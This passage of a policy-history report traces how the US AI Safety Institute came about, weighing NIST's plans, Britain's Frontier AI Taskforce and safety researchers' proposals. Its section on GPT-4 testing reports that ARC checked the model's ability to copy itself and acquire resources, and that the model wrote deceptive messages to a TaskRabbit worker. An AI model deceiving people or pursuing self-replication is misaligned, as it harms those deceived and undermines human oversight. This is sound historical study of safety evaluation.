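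Congress has not passed the outline, and it is weak evidence that Washington was acting on its own. In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI had recommended a licensing agency to the senators' subcommittee. In July, the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists who warn about catastrophic risk. Blumenthal and Hawley had their own reasons to distrust technology companies, but by September they had also heard the safety community's case in detail.

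Of the five, only the Blumenthal–Hawley agency would clearly have had the power to require pre-deployment testing, and it was the least likely to be created. The July commitments covered unreleased models but left the companies in charge of the tests. The Energy Department and the NSA could plausibly have taken on pre-release testing later.

### Did NIST plan to test frontier models?

People who say the institute was inevitable often give evidence that NIST would have done more on AI, then conclude that it would have tested frontier models, which is a separate claim. NIST would almost certainly have done more on AI, because Congress had ordered the framework, ChatGPT had made AI urgent, and NIST had already started its working group. But testing frontier models required someone to decide that government employees should examine unreleased models for dangerous capabilities.

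Tabassi's October testimony is the best public evidence of NIST's plans just before the institute was created. She described research on bias, explainability, privacy and security, along with tests of biometrics, computer vision and search technology. She also mentioned Dioptra, software NIST had built to help researchers test whether attacks can fool or break machine learning systems. Evaluating dangerous capabilities takes different skills, because researchers have to find out whether someone can use an AI system to harm others.

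Some of what Tabassi told Congress supports the idea that NIST was moving towards the institute's work. She said new evaluations would aim to identify "risks and harms of systems before they are deployed". But she added that NIST would define data and testing infrastructure so that AI developers could detect the harms. She did not mention NIST testing unreleased frontier models, and she called its current efforts "only a small" portion of the research that trustworthy AI would need.

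Her silence is moderate evidence at most. An official testifying in October 2023 could not have revealed an institute that the vice president was about to announce, even if it was fully planned. But she could more easily have mentioned earlier work on dangerous capabilities, which would have impressed the committee and given nothing away. She described so much else, even a fortnightly series of talks on measuring AI, that there was probably little such work to mention.

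The funding is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Congress had authorized $85.18 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2024, which covered everything in the 2020 provisions, from computer chips to documentation for datasets. Neither those provisions nor the 2022 additions set aside money for testing frontier models.

In June 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, presented its plans alongside Tabassi. Her slides, in Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024), included the aim to "establish a new government capability to directly test frontier models". The word "new" fits with Tabassi's testimony, though it proves little alone because new directors tend to describe their work as new. Kelly also said the team drew its talent from frontier laboratories and universities as well as government.

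### Would ChatGPT and the president have closed the gap?

Someone who thinks the institute was coming anyway can reasonably reply that NIST wrote most of the framework before ChatGPT existed. NIST dates the concept paper to December 2021, the first draft to March 2022 and the second to August 2022. Unsurprisingly, it did not plan to test models that few people in government had heard of. Once the public and the president became worried about AI, NIST would have adapted, as it did when face recognition companies wanted faster tests. It could have hired staff and borrowed methods. On this argument, what NIST lacked in early 2023 is weak evidence of what it would have had by 2024.

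This view is partly right. Agencies develop new abilities when presidents demand them, and Biden had announced by July that he was preparing an executive order.

But Biden's order did not ask for such an institute. It left red-teaming to the companies and had NIST write the guidelines. Even with safety researchers active in Washington, the president's instructions stayed close to NIST's traditional role, and they would probably not have gone further without those researchers. Commerce could still have gone beyond its instructions for its own reasons, but someone had to propose it, and NIST's history does not show who did.

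Two evaluation programmes elsewhere in NIST also give a rough picture of what the agency might have done after ChatGPT if nobody had suggested anything else. NIST's existing AI staff launched both in spring 2024, and the programmes appear in Tabassi's slides with their teams. One was a challenge on generative AI, largely about telling machine-made content from human work. The other, ARIA, looked at the risks and effects of AI when people use it in realistic settings. Both extended NIST's long tradition of open evaluations, and neither was designed to check unreleased models for dangerous capabilities.

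It is only a rough picture, because by 2024 NIST had an institute working on dangerous capabilities, and Tabassi's colleagues may have left that work to Kelly's team. Without the institute, a worried White House might have asked them to take on frontier models, or turned to the Energy Department, whose staff already knew how to handle weapons secrets.

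## The view that the United States followed Britain

Unlike NIST's history, Britain's example might explain why American officials decided that government employees should test unreleased AI models. When Raimondo announced the American institute, the British government had already spent months building a team to test frontier models, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had just said that the team would become an AI Safety Institute. On this view, American officials had little to invent because they could copy Britain.

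### From taskforce to institute

Britain set up the team, then called the Foundation Model Taskforce, in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, helped design it that spring, according to TIME. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June and reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary.

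Hogarth started with almost no technical staff. The department that housed the taskforce had one frontier AI researcher among its roughly 1,500 civil servants, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. On 7 September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), by then under its new name, reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of frontier AI experience between them, up from Rajkumar's three. Hogarth wrote in his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, that the team had since tripled in capacity and reached 150 years. Years of experience are an odd way to measure a team, but the growth was fast for a government department.

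The taskforce's main job was to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Hogarth argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, since otherwise the companies would be marking their own homework. Sunak (2023) made the same comparison in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October, when he announced "the world's first AI Safety Institute". He said it would test new types of AI for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers, and that only governments could properly assess threats to national security.

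On 1 November, six days after his speech, Raimondo announced the American institute at Sunak's summit. It had the same name as the British one, with "US" added in front. The next day the taskforce formally became the British institute, keeping Hogarth and its advisory board, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

### What Britain could have supplied

The similarity in function is better evidence for this view than the more obvious similarities in date and name. The White House promised that the new institute would do some testing itself. Neither NIST's past nor Biden's order explains that promise, but testing by government staff was the whole purpose of the British taskforce.

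Britain's summit also gave the administration a deadline. Politico's report from the summit, reprinted in the Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024), quotes aides saying that Harris "doesn't like to come empty handed" on foreign trips. Several officials said she had pressed the administration for announcements to make and a finished executive order to promote. A new institute suited her purpose well because the Commerce Department could create one by itself.

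Rivalry may have mattered too. Most of the leading AI companies were American, but British officials were arranging to examine their models. Sunak boasted that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access". This was overstated, since Politico described the taskforce as still in talks about access, and many companies had not provided models before release even by April 2024. Still, American officials could reasonably have disliked the prospect of the British government knowing more than their own about OpenAI's next model. No official is on record giving this as a reason, so it is only a plausible motive.

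### Imitation, competition or coordination

Reporters at the time disagreed about whether the United States was following Britain. Stickings (2023), writing for The National, described Harris's announcement as "imitating a move last week" by Sunak. Politico's reporters treated it as a show of power, opening with the line "Kamala just showed Rishi who's boss". Some people at the summit also thought Harris had upstaged her host, according to Gulf Times' *AI summit a start but global deal a distant hope*.

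The talk of competition was partly true. Harris's aides told Politico that she wanted the American approach to be the blueprint for every country, including Britain. Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, called the timing of the American announcements "insensitive" in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). Bloomberg also quoted Raimondo telling the summit that "we will compete as nations".

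However, most of Raimondo's remarks about Britain concerned cooperation. In her speech, she promised a formal partnership and said the United States was working towards shared information, joint research "and ultimately policy alignment" with other countries. In a statement for the British press release the next day, she said the two institutes would work "in lockstep". NIST said that its institute would align its capability evaluations and red-teaming guidance with those of allied countries.

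By 2 November the British government was describing the partnership as already agreed. It seems more likely that the two governments had been talking for longer than a week than that they arranged a partnership between two unopened offices in that time.

### When American planning began

The best public evidence on whether the United States followed Britain is a Bloomberg article of 2 November. In it, a British official said the United States had told Britain "months ago" of its plan to open its own institute, and that the two sides had timed the announcement to coincide with the summit. An American official said the administration had worked very closely with Britain on the summit and the policy announcements.

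If the British official was right, the two governments had discussed an American institute well before either announced one, and Sunak's speech of 26 October can't have given the Americans the idea. But this is a single anonymous remark, and the official had a reason to make it, because a coordinated announcement was less embarrassing for Britain than a surprise one. The remark also worked against Britain's interest, since it undercut any suggestion that Washington had copied Sunak. On balance it deserves a fair amount of weight, though no document has confirmed it.

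NIST's call for consortium members is weaker evidence than it first appears. The Federal Register published the notice on 2 November, but its printed filing time is 8:45 am the previous day, so NIST must have drafted it before Raimondo and Harris finished their announcements. The notice already included a web address for the institute. In it, NIST justified the consortium by citing Biden's order and the roadmap for its risk framework, which listed gaps in its ability to evaluate AI, and didn't mention Britain.

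All of this is consistent with months of planning, but also with a few hectic days after Sunak's speech, because the notice is only two pages long and largely repeats tasks from Biden's order. The notice's failure to mention Britain is also weak evidence, since an agency inviting American organisations to sign research agreements has little reason to discuss a foreign government.

So what could Britain have caused? The answer depends on when American planning began:

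| Start of American planning | What Britain could have caused |
|---|---|
| Before April 2023 | The date of the announcement and perhaps the name, but not the idea |
| Between April and late October 2023 | Also the idea of a government testing team, through the taskforce |
| After 26 October 2023 | Also the decision to have an institute at all, through Sunak's speech |

The phrase "months ago" points to the middle row. By the summer of 2023, American officials could easily have learned about the taskforce. Sunak had visited Washington in June to seek Biden's backing for the summit, and ITPro Today quotes him saying that he and Biden had "agreed to work together on AI safety". The American plan probably did predate the British institute, but this does not show that the plan was independent of Britain.

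It also does not show that the plan came from Britain, because the White House was negotiating its voluntary commitments with AI companies in the same months. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the American institute from April 2024 to January 2025, describes both influences in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025). He recalled that Britain had already announced its institute when Harris announced an American one. He said the American institute's main purpose was to design and run the tests that the companies had agreed to in the commitments.

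Reich wasn't there for the decision, though, and he said he had no direct insight into the negotiations. He also described the commitments as giving the government access to unreleased models, while the published text left companies to choose their own outside testers. He may have been interpreting the July 2023 deal in light of the institute's later work.

Official American accounts, such as one from the US Department of Commerce in February 2024, credit Biden's order and leave Britain out. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, an interview at the Washington think tank, the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described herself as one of the driving forces behind the order and said she had also helped lead the White House's engagement with other countries on AI. She therefore had connections to both possible origins of the institute.

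The American plans may even have had some influence on Britain's. If Sunak knew by October that the Americans would announce an institute at his summit, he had a good reason to announce his own the week before, while he could still call it the world's first. This is speculation, but it fits the British official's account at least as well as the idea that the United States imitated Britain in the last week of October.

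### Who built the British body

Even if the Americans did copy Britain, the safety community could still deserve some of the credit, because its members were involved in the British body from early on. The taskforce's first advisory board had seven members:

- Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, who warns about catastrophic risk;
- Paul Christiano, who co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a safety non-profit, and had led a team at OpenAI working on how to align language models (he later took a post at the American institute);
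- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency;
- Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser;
- Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security;
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a senior doctor;
- Matt Clifford, the vice-chair.

Two of the seven advisory board members belonged to the safety community, by this report's definition, and three worked in national security. Even without Bengio and Christiano, the board would have had reason to take bioweapons and cyberattacks seriously.

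The community was better represented among the staff and partners. Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor of machine learning, became research director, and David Krueger, whose Cambridge group worked partly on AI alignment, helped to plan the research. Hogarth's early recruits included people from DeepMind and Microsoft, and from three organisations central to the community: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human Compatible AI.

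The taskforce turned to ARC Evals, ARC's testing group, for methods. ARC Evals had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release to see whether the models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. Very few people had done such work in 2023. The taskforce also worked with Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and RAND, a research institute with long experience in defence. But other partners came from outside the community. Trail of Bits, a security company, studied cyber risks, and the Collective Intelligence Project helped design tests of AI's effects on society.

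The safety community did a lot to determine what the taskforce could test, but it is less clear whether Britain created the taskforce because of that community. The government committed the £100 million in April, before the Center for AI Safety published its statement at the end of May comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The taskforce's original name, which techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* also records, referred to a type of model, not a danger. The taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and Hogarth said this was because frontier risks could be serious.

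Sunak asked the heads of three AI companies at a meeting in Downing Street why they had signed the statement, two people who knew about the meeting told TIME. He then invited them to the summit, and he quoted the statement when he announced the institute in October. The community's warning seems to have worried him partly because the people building the technology had endorsed it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but also executives from companies with much weaker ties to the community than Anthropic's.

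### Did Washington respond to what the researchers had added?

Even if the United States followed Britain, the safety community's credit for the American institute depends on which features of the British one mattered to American officials. If those officials cared only that Britain had an institute and was about to host a summit, then the researchers changed features of Britain's effort that didn't lead to the American institute.

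Harris's speech supports that reading. Politico called her plea for a broader idea of AI safety a "gentle rebuke" to Sunak, and White House officials said she had included it deliberately. She probably wouldn't have given that speech if she had been drawn to Britain's institute by its focus on extinction.

Raimondo's speech supports the opposite reading. She said the summit's participants had gathered to address "the unique dangers of the most advanced AI", including the risk that systems "may not operate as we intend". She also described the institute's work as a "frontier AI safety mission". This language is much closer to the taskforce's outlook than to Harris's, and Raimondo ran the department that would house the institute. But it did not necessarily come from Britain, since she also cited the companies' voluntary commitments.

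Britain most plausibly influenced the American institute through its example of testing models. Its taskforce showed that a government could recruit people who knew how to examine frontier models and could ask companies for access. Safety researchers supplied much of that expertise. If this example led American officials to want an institute that ran its own tests, the researchers deserve part of the credit for that element of the design. They deserve much less credit for any British influence on the decision to create an institute at all, because a British testing team staffed only by intelligence officers and computer scientists might have impressed American officials just as much.

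### What happened in other countries

Other governments soon created similar bodies. Japan opened one in February 2024. In May 2024 leaders meeting in Seoul agreed to form a network of institutes, which Reich recalled started work that November with ten governments as members. South Korea and Canada also founded institutes in November 2024, France followed in January 2025, and Australia announced one in November 2025. The European Union joined the network with its AI Office, which also enforces the EU's AI law. Kenya joined without announcing any details of an institute.

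Japan and Singapore set up AI safety institutes early, though neither had much organised advocacy about catastrophic AI risk in 2023. This suggests that governments can create these institutes without pressure from safety advocates.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is mostly an existing research centre with a new name. The government founded the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in June 2022, before ChatGPT, and renamed it the Singapore AI Safety Institute in May 2024. The centre gets about S$10 million a year. It also took on some testing. Singapore had agreed with Britain in November 2023 to build tools for evaluating frontier models, and its minister for communications, Josephine Teo, said then that she agreed "with the principle that governments should develop capabilities to test" them.

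Japan created a new office within a public agency for information technology. It had about 23 people in six teams, overseen by a council and a steering committee. Akiko Murakami, who had worked at IBM Japan and the insurer Sompo Japan, became its director. This structure looks better suited to writing guidance and coordinating ministries than to probing secret models. The office does, however, belong to an international network that has run joint testing exercises, including one in July 2025 on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Unlike Britain, Japan did not start by hiring a team of researchers to examine the most capable models before release.

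These cases suggest that once an ally has an AI safety institute, a government can be persuaded to open one without much pressure from safety advocates at home. They also suggest that a government can copy the name much more easily than the work. If Britain's example was the main cause of the American institute, we might expect it to resemble Japan's, with a small staff, a committee structure and an emphasis on guidance. The plan the White House published in November 2023 was more ambitious, so something besides the British example probably contributed.

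The comparison is clearly weak in one respect: Japan and Singapore were joining a group that Britain and the United States had already started, and that would not have existed without the Bletchley summit. The year between ChatGPT's release and the summit is better evidence of whether the United States would have created an institute without Britain's example. Every government mentioned here had the same reason for alarm during that year, yet Britain claimed in November 2023 to have built the first team in any G7 government that could evaluate frontier models. Alarm over ChatGPT was evidently not enough to produce such a team quickly in most rich countries.

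Unlike a typical rich country, though, the United States had most of the AI companies, a standards agency that had tested commercial algorithms for decades, and a president who had just ordered work on AI evaluation. Without Britain's taskforce and summit, Commerce would probably still have opened some kind of AI testing office, but not on 1 November 2023 and perhaps not under the name "safety institute". A likely time was 2024, as NIST worked towards the July deadline in Biden's order. That delay would have left the new office much less time to hire testers and sign agreements with companies before Biden left the White House in January 2025.

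## The view that the safety community supplied the idea and the push

Washington's own plans and Britain's example don't explain who first thought that a government should test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. NIST had tested commercial algorithms for decades, but not for such capabilities. Britain's taskforce relied heavily on safety researchers who had already looked for them. Some of those researchers, and a few people at AI companies, had been publishing proposals for government testing since 2021. On this view, American officials took the idea from their work, and people close to the safety community then persuaded the White House and the Commerce Department to act on it.

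### Measuring AI inside government

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that AI kept surprising governments because they had poor information about it. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to build a permanent capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Government staff would run standard tests on commercial systems, follow progress on research benchmarks, and track who was using large amounts of computing power.

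They thought governments should do the core of this work themselves and contract out the rest. Civil servants who ran tests would gain skills that other departments could use. Companies would also find it harder to "mark their own work", which is close to the reason Ian Hogarth gave for Britain's taskforce two years later.

But Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments test commercially available AI, not unreleased models. They wrote in a footnote that governments would not seek more access than an ordinary customer gets. Their examples mostly concerned bias, economic competitiveness and research funding. One of their main examples of a government test was NIST's study of demographic differences in face recognition, so the idea that government staff could test companies' AI came partly from NIST.

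They suggested that a government could give more money to an existing team or, more ambitiously, set up a new team or department. They thanked several people for comments on their drafts, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Matt Clifford, who later helped design Britain's taskforce. Clifford had therefore heard the argument for testing AI inside government about two years before Britain acted on it. Their acknowledgements did not include Raimondo, Elizabeth Kelly or Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI.

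### The tests of GPT-4

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it had given the Alignment Research Center (ARC) early access to several versions of GPT-4 so that ARC could test whether a model can copy itself and acquire resources. To do this, a model might have to earn money online, rent servers, install a copy of itself and keep that copy running. Some researchers worry that an AI system would seek money and computers while pursuing some other goal, because they are useful for almost any goal.

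ARC's preliminary experiments found that GPT-4 was ineffective at this. However, ARC could not train the model further for the task (fine-tuning), which might have revealed more ability. OpenAI also released a later version than those ARC had tested, with some improvements relevant to the task.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) reports that ARC used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. It also reports that OpenAI and its other testers examined whether the model could help with cyberattacks or buy certain chemicals. So OpenAI was already looking for some dangerous capabilities without ARC.

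On 17 March 2023, ARC posted more information about its tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (METR, 2023). ARC's testing group was later renamed METR. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the group said it should not be considered to have "audited" either model and described the work as "informal pilots". This description is probably accurate, since it plays down the group's own importance.

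ARC's tests showed that two leading developers would let outsiders look for dangerous capabilities before a model's release, though the tests did not involve a request to any government. They are also a likely source of the item on models copying themselves in the White House's July commitments, since so few other people were testing for this ability.

### From outside audits to regulation

In May 2023 "Model evaluation for extreme risks", by Shevlane and 20 co-authors, set out a general plan for this kind of testing. The co-authors included Clark, Christiano, Whittlestone and Yoshua Bengio, along with staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The paper proposed that developers test whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, and whether it is inclined to. It defined extreme harm roughly as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It listed nine dangerous capabilities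 a model might have, including carrying out cyberattacks, acquiring weapons, manipulating people and spreading copies of itself.

Under their plan, a developer would test weaker models before training a stronger one, and test the stronger one at intervals during training. Outside researchers and auditors would then get access to it before release. If the results were bad enough, the developer could pause training or withhold the model.

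They suggested that policymakers do four things:

- track the development of dangerous capabilities, perhaps by having companies formally report their results;
- invest in organisations that evaluate models from outside the companies;
- require external audits of highly capable models;
- write these evaluations into the rules for releasing AI.

Under the proposal by Shevlane and colleagues, governments would pay for tests or require them, and other people would run most of them. The proposal did not include a government testing team like the one Hogarth was about to build in Britain.

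Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* that a regulator would need safety standards, information about what companies were building, and some way to make companies comply. The options for compliance ranged from voluntary certification, through fines, to requiring a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. The regulator might audit companies itself or use third parties. They also wanted governments to hire experts in frontier AI, because companies can easily capture a regulator that knows much less than they do. They explicitly declined to say which agency, new or existing, should enforce the standards, and mentioned NIST in a footnote about existing standards work.

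The influence of Anderljung and colleagues is easiest to see in the wording of Biden's order. They gave four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation, carrying out cyberattacks, and escaping human control. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model lists the same examples except disinformation. They wrote of evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order uses the same phrase with "or" instead of "and".

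The shared phrase is strong evidence that ideas from the safety community reached the people who wrote the order. Two groups are unlikely to have come up with such an odd phrase independently, although both may have taken it from an earlier document. But the paper's 24 authors included people from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a large law firm, so the phrase can't be credited to the safety community alone. It also concerns which models the government should worry about. Commerce decided separately that government staff should test those models.

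### Anthropic's proposal for NIST

Anthropic was much more specific about which agency should do the work. In *An AI Policy Tool for Today*, published on 20 April 2023, it asked Congress to raise NIST's AI funding by $15 million over the 2023 level, $10 million more than the $5 million increase NIST had already requested.

The memo behind the request, Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), proposed using the money to add 22 posts at NIST, about 11 of which NIST had requested. This would roughly double NIST's AI staff. The staff would check whether existing AI tests were scientifically valid, design better ones, and write standards for finding weaknesses in general-purpose systems. NIST could also create a "voluntary, centrally run testbed" for large language models, similar to its face recognition tests, to help developers catch risks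 before release.

The testbed was the closest of these proposals to the institute that Raimondo announced six months later, since both involved voluntary pre-deployment testing of language models at NIST. The memo also cited Whittlestone and Clark, which links their general proposal in 2021 to the memo's specific request about NIST in 2023.

But Anthropic asked for more money for NIST, not a new institute, and presented this as simpler than creating the new federal agencies that others wanted. In VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*, Clark said the government could do it that day without "anything too wild". The memo was mostly about American innovation, public trust and competitiveness, and did not mention weapons or loss of control. This may have been tactful wording for Congress, but it means the memo did not specifically request dangerous-capability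 evaluations.

Anthropic also gave the Commerce Department its views on model testing in writing. In June, almost five months before the announcement, Anthropic (2023) answered a public request for comments from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which, like NIST, is a Commerce agency. It gave advice on evaluating and auditing advanced models, and considered how NTIA might coordinate standards with NIST.

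The table compares who would have done the testing under each proposal, and in what institution.

| Proposal | Who would test | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and Clark, August 2021 | Government staff, with some work contracted out | An existing team, a new team or a new department |
| Anthropic, April 2023 | NIST, with developers taking part voluntarily | NIST as it was, with about twice the AI staff |
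| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Developers, outside researchers and auditors | None specified |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Developers and outside experts, with possible audits by regulators | A regulator, new or existing |

Together, these four documents described nearly everything a new institute at NIST would do, but none of them proposed creating one. An official who had read all four could quickly have combined their ideas into a proposal. Even without reading them, an official who knew about NIST's face recognition tests and Britain's taskforce could have come up with something similar, though probably with a vaguer list of dangers to test for.

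### RAND and the tasks for NIST

The reporting on outside influence is most detailed about RAND. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) wrote that his Politico colleague Brendan Bordelon had found RAND's "fingerprints" on the executive order. Republican Senator Ted Cruz summarised Bordelon's findings in a 2024 letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz wrote that, according to Politico, RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4 of the order.

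Section 4 contains both the order's three evaluation tasks for NIST and the rules that required developers to report on their models. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), which summarises Politico's article, emphasises the reporting rules. RAND's work on section 4 therefore doesn't establish that it drafted the NIST tasks, though it may have.

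The order did not ask NIST to test models itself, so even if RAND wrote all of the NIST tasks, that would not explain why the institute was meant to do so.

RAND's spokesman played down its role, saying that it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. But if RAND was the first to recommend a provision, the order might not have included it otherwise. RAND would have made little difference if the White House had already decided what it wanted and RAND only helped with the wording. An AI researcher made a similar point to Politico, in a remark quoted by the conservative website Liberty Nation, saying that recommending provisions first had made RAND an "influence operation".

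Cruz also noted that the order contained all six policies a senior RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had recommended to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the White House was finishing the order by then, and if RAND staff had been helping to draft it, Alstott may have been recommending policies he already expected it to include.

Alstott was less successful with his proposal to license advanced AI. In April he had circulated a detailed plan, which he claimed to have shared with about 40 congressional staff, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Biden's order required companies to report on their models but not to obtain licences.

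### The officials and their accounts

Some officials had close ties to organisations that safety funders supported. Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), then held senior technology posts in Biden's White House before running RAND. Politico reported that CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about catastrophic AI risk and financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021.

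Buchanan was a Georgetown professor before he joined the White House in 2021, according to the podcast Washington AI Network. He also had ties to CSET, but the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* cautioned that these ties did not mean CSET or its donors dictated his opinions. The caution carries some weight because the article is about that sort of influence.

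A past job or a grant shows that people had access to officials, but not that they changed what the officials decided. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, Buchanan recalled that when he arrived at the White House he was already convinced that AI would be important for national security and that computing power would be central to it. Someone with those views could easily want the government to know whether a new model can break into computer networks, even if he had never worried about human extinction. Buchanan is not clearly a member of the safety community by this report's definition, so he would still have been in the White House if the community had stayed away from government in 2023.

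The same is true of Kelly and Raimondo. Kelly told CSIS that she had spent most of her career in public service, and she came to the institute from the National Economic Council, which advises the president on economic policy. Raimondo had been a venture capitalist and the governor of Rhode Island.

These officials have tended to credit the administration when discussing the institute's origins, as Raimondo did at Bletchley when she cited Biden's order. The CSIS page for a 2024 interview, *U.S. Priorities for Domestic and International AI Governance with Ben Buchanan*, lists the institute among the administration's biggest achievements in AI policy. None of these statements identifies who first proposed it. Officials have reason to present a decision as their own, so their failure to credit safety researchers is only weak evidence that the researchers played no part.

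### Claims of credit and of capture

According to Cruz, Matheny said days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Cruz and Matheny therefore agree that RAND contributed to the order, but each had something to gain from saying so. RAND depends on funders who want to see results, while Cruz wanted to discredit the order. Cruz's letter is mainly about censorship, and he described NIST's future safety standards as "woke".

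RAND had received grants from Open Philanthropy that year, including $5.5 million in April for research on AI risks and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* records another $10.5 million in October for Matheny to spend as he saw fit, part of which he used to produce information for policymakers about new technology. The October grant came too late to pay for most of RAND's work on the order. The spring grants could have supported that work, though RAND denied that they affected its recommendations.

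Politico's reporters made a broader allegation in October 2023. They found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit. Critics such as Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said the network was drawing attention to speculative dangers and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Horizon replied that it did not choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. However, Open Philanthropy had stated in a document last updated in August 2022 that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks.

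The fellowships are fairly weak evidence about the institute, because most of the fellows Politico described were poorly placed to affect it. The article listed fellows at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, but none at Commerce. Fellows in Congress could help write bills, but Commerce did not need legislation to open the institute.

One of the fellows worked for the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST. Two months after Politico's article, the committee's leaders sent NIST their letter criticising AI safety research, so any attempt by the fellow to win the committee over to the community's views had failed.

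Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, later went further than Politico. According to FedScoop, he said the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and used the institute to run "x-risk evals", meaning tests for risks to human existence. He was describing what the institute did after it opened, which is some evidence about its design but very little about who proposed it. He was also arguing that NIST should concentrate on standards, which is an easier case to make if model testing was a fringe group's idea.

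The agreement between critics and participants is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems, particularly since most of it concerns the executive order rather than the institute. The safety community's ideas and advice clearly reached the administration, so this account passes its hoop test. But it lacks a smoking gun, because none of these proposals, letters or interviews connects a particular proposal to Commerce's decision to open the institute.

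### If Anthropic counts as industry

If Anthropic counts as part of the safety community, that community has a claim to most of the institute's design. Whittlestone and Clark argued for testing inside government, ARC tested models before release, Shevlane and colleagues listed what to look for, and Anthropic suggested that NIST run the tests. Clark was also a persistent advocate for the proposals. He co-wrote two of them, promoted a third in the press, and held a public conversation with the head of NIST's AI programme in June.

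If Anthropic is not counted as part of the safety community, the community still gets credit for ARC's tests, most of the work on dangerous capabilities, RAND's advice to the White House and half of the 2021 paper. It loses credit for the only one of these proposals that gave the testing to NIST, but NIST was the obvious agency for such work. Excluding Anthropic does more to weaken the claim that the community supplied the push, because Anthropic's campaign is the best-documented effort, apart from RAND's contribution to the executive order, to get the government to do something like what the institute did.

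Anthropic's commercial motives are hard to separate from the community's influence. The company had close ties to the community's main funder. Moskovitz was an early investor, and Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board. But the company also disagreed with prominent people in the community about licensing. While Alstott and Matheny were recommending licences for advanced AI, Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". A voluntary testbed at NIST suited a young AI company better, because it would offer official reassurance about the company's models without giving anyone the power to block them.

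Other companies might eventually have supported something similar. In April 2024 more than 80 organisations asked Congress to fund NIST's AI work in full, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* (2024). The leaders of the effort included the Center for AI Safety and BSA, a trade association for software companies. But the institute already existed by then, and it is easier to support an agency's budget than to propose a new task for it. So the letter shows that industry was comfortable with NIST working on AI, but not that another company would have made Anthropic's proposal in 2023.

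If the safety community had stayed out of government from early 2023, officials could still have read its published papers. Anthropic's proposal would also have reached Congress and Commerce, if Anthropic is considered part of the industry. But officials would not have had RAND's drafts, or perhaps the detailed list of dangers in Biden's order. NIST might then have built a testbed for language models that checked mainly for accuracy, bias and security flaws, and left weapons to the Energy Department.

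## Whether hiring safety researchers changed what the institute did

Commerce announced the institute in November 2023 and named its leaders in 2024, two in February and five in April, so hiring them cannot be why the institute was created. But Raimondo's choices show what kind of office she wanted once she had to staff one, and the people she chose may have changed what the institute tested and how well it tested.

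### The seven leaders

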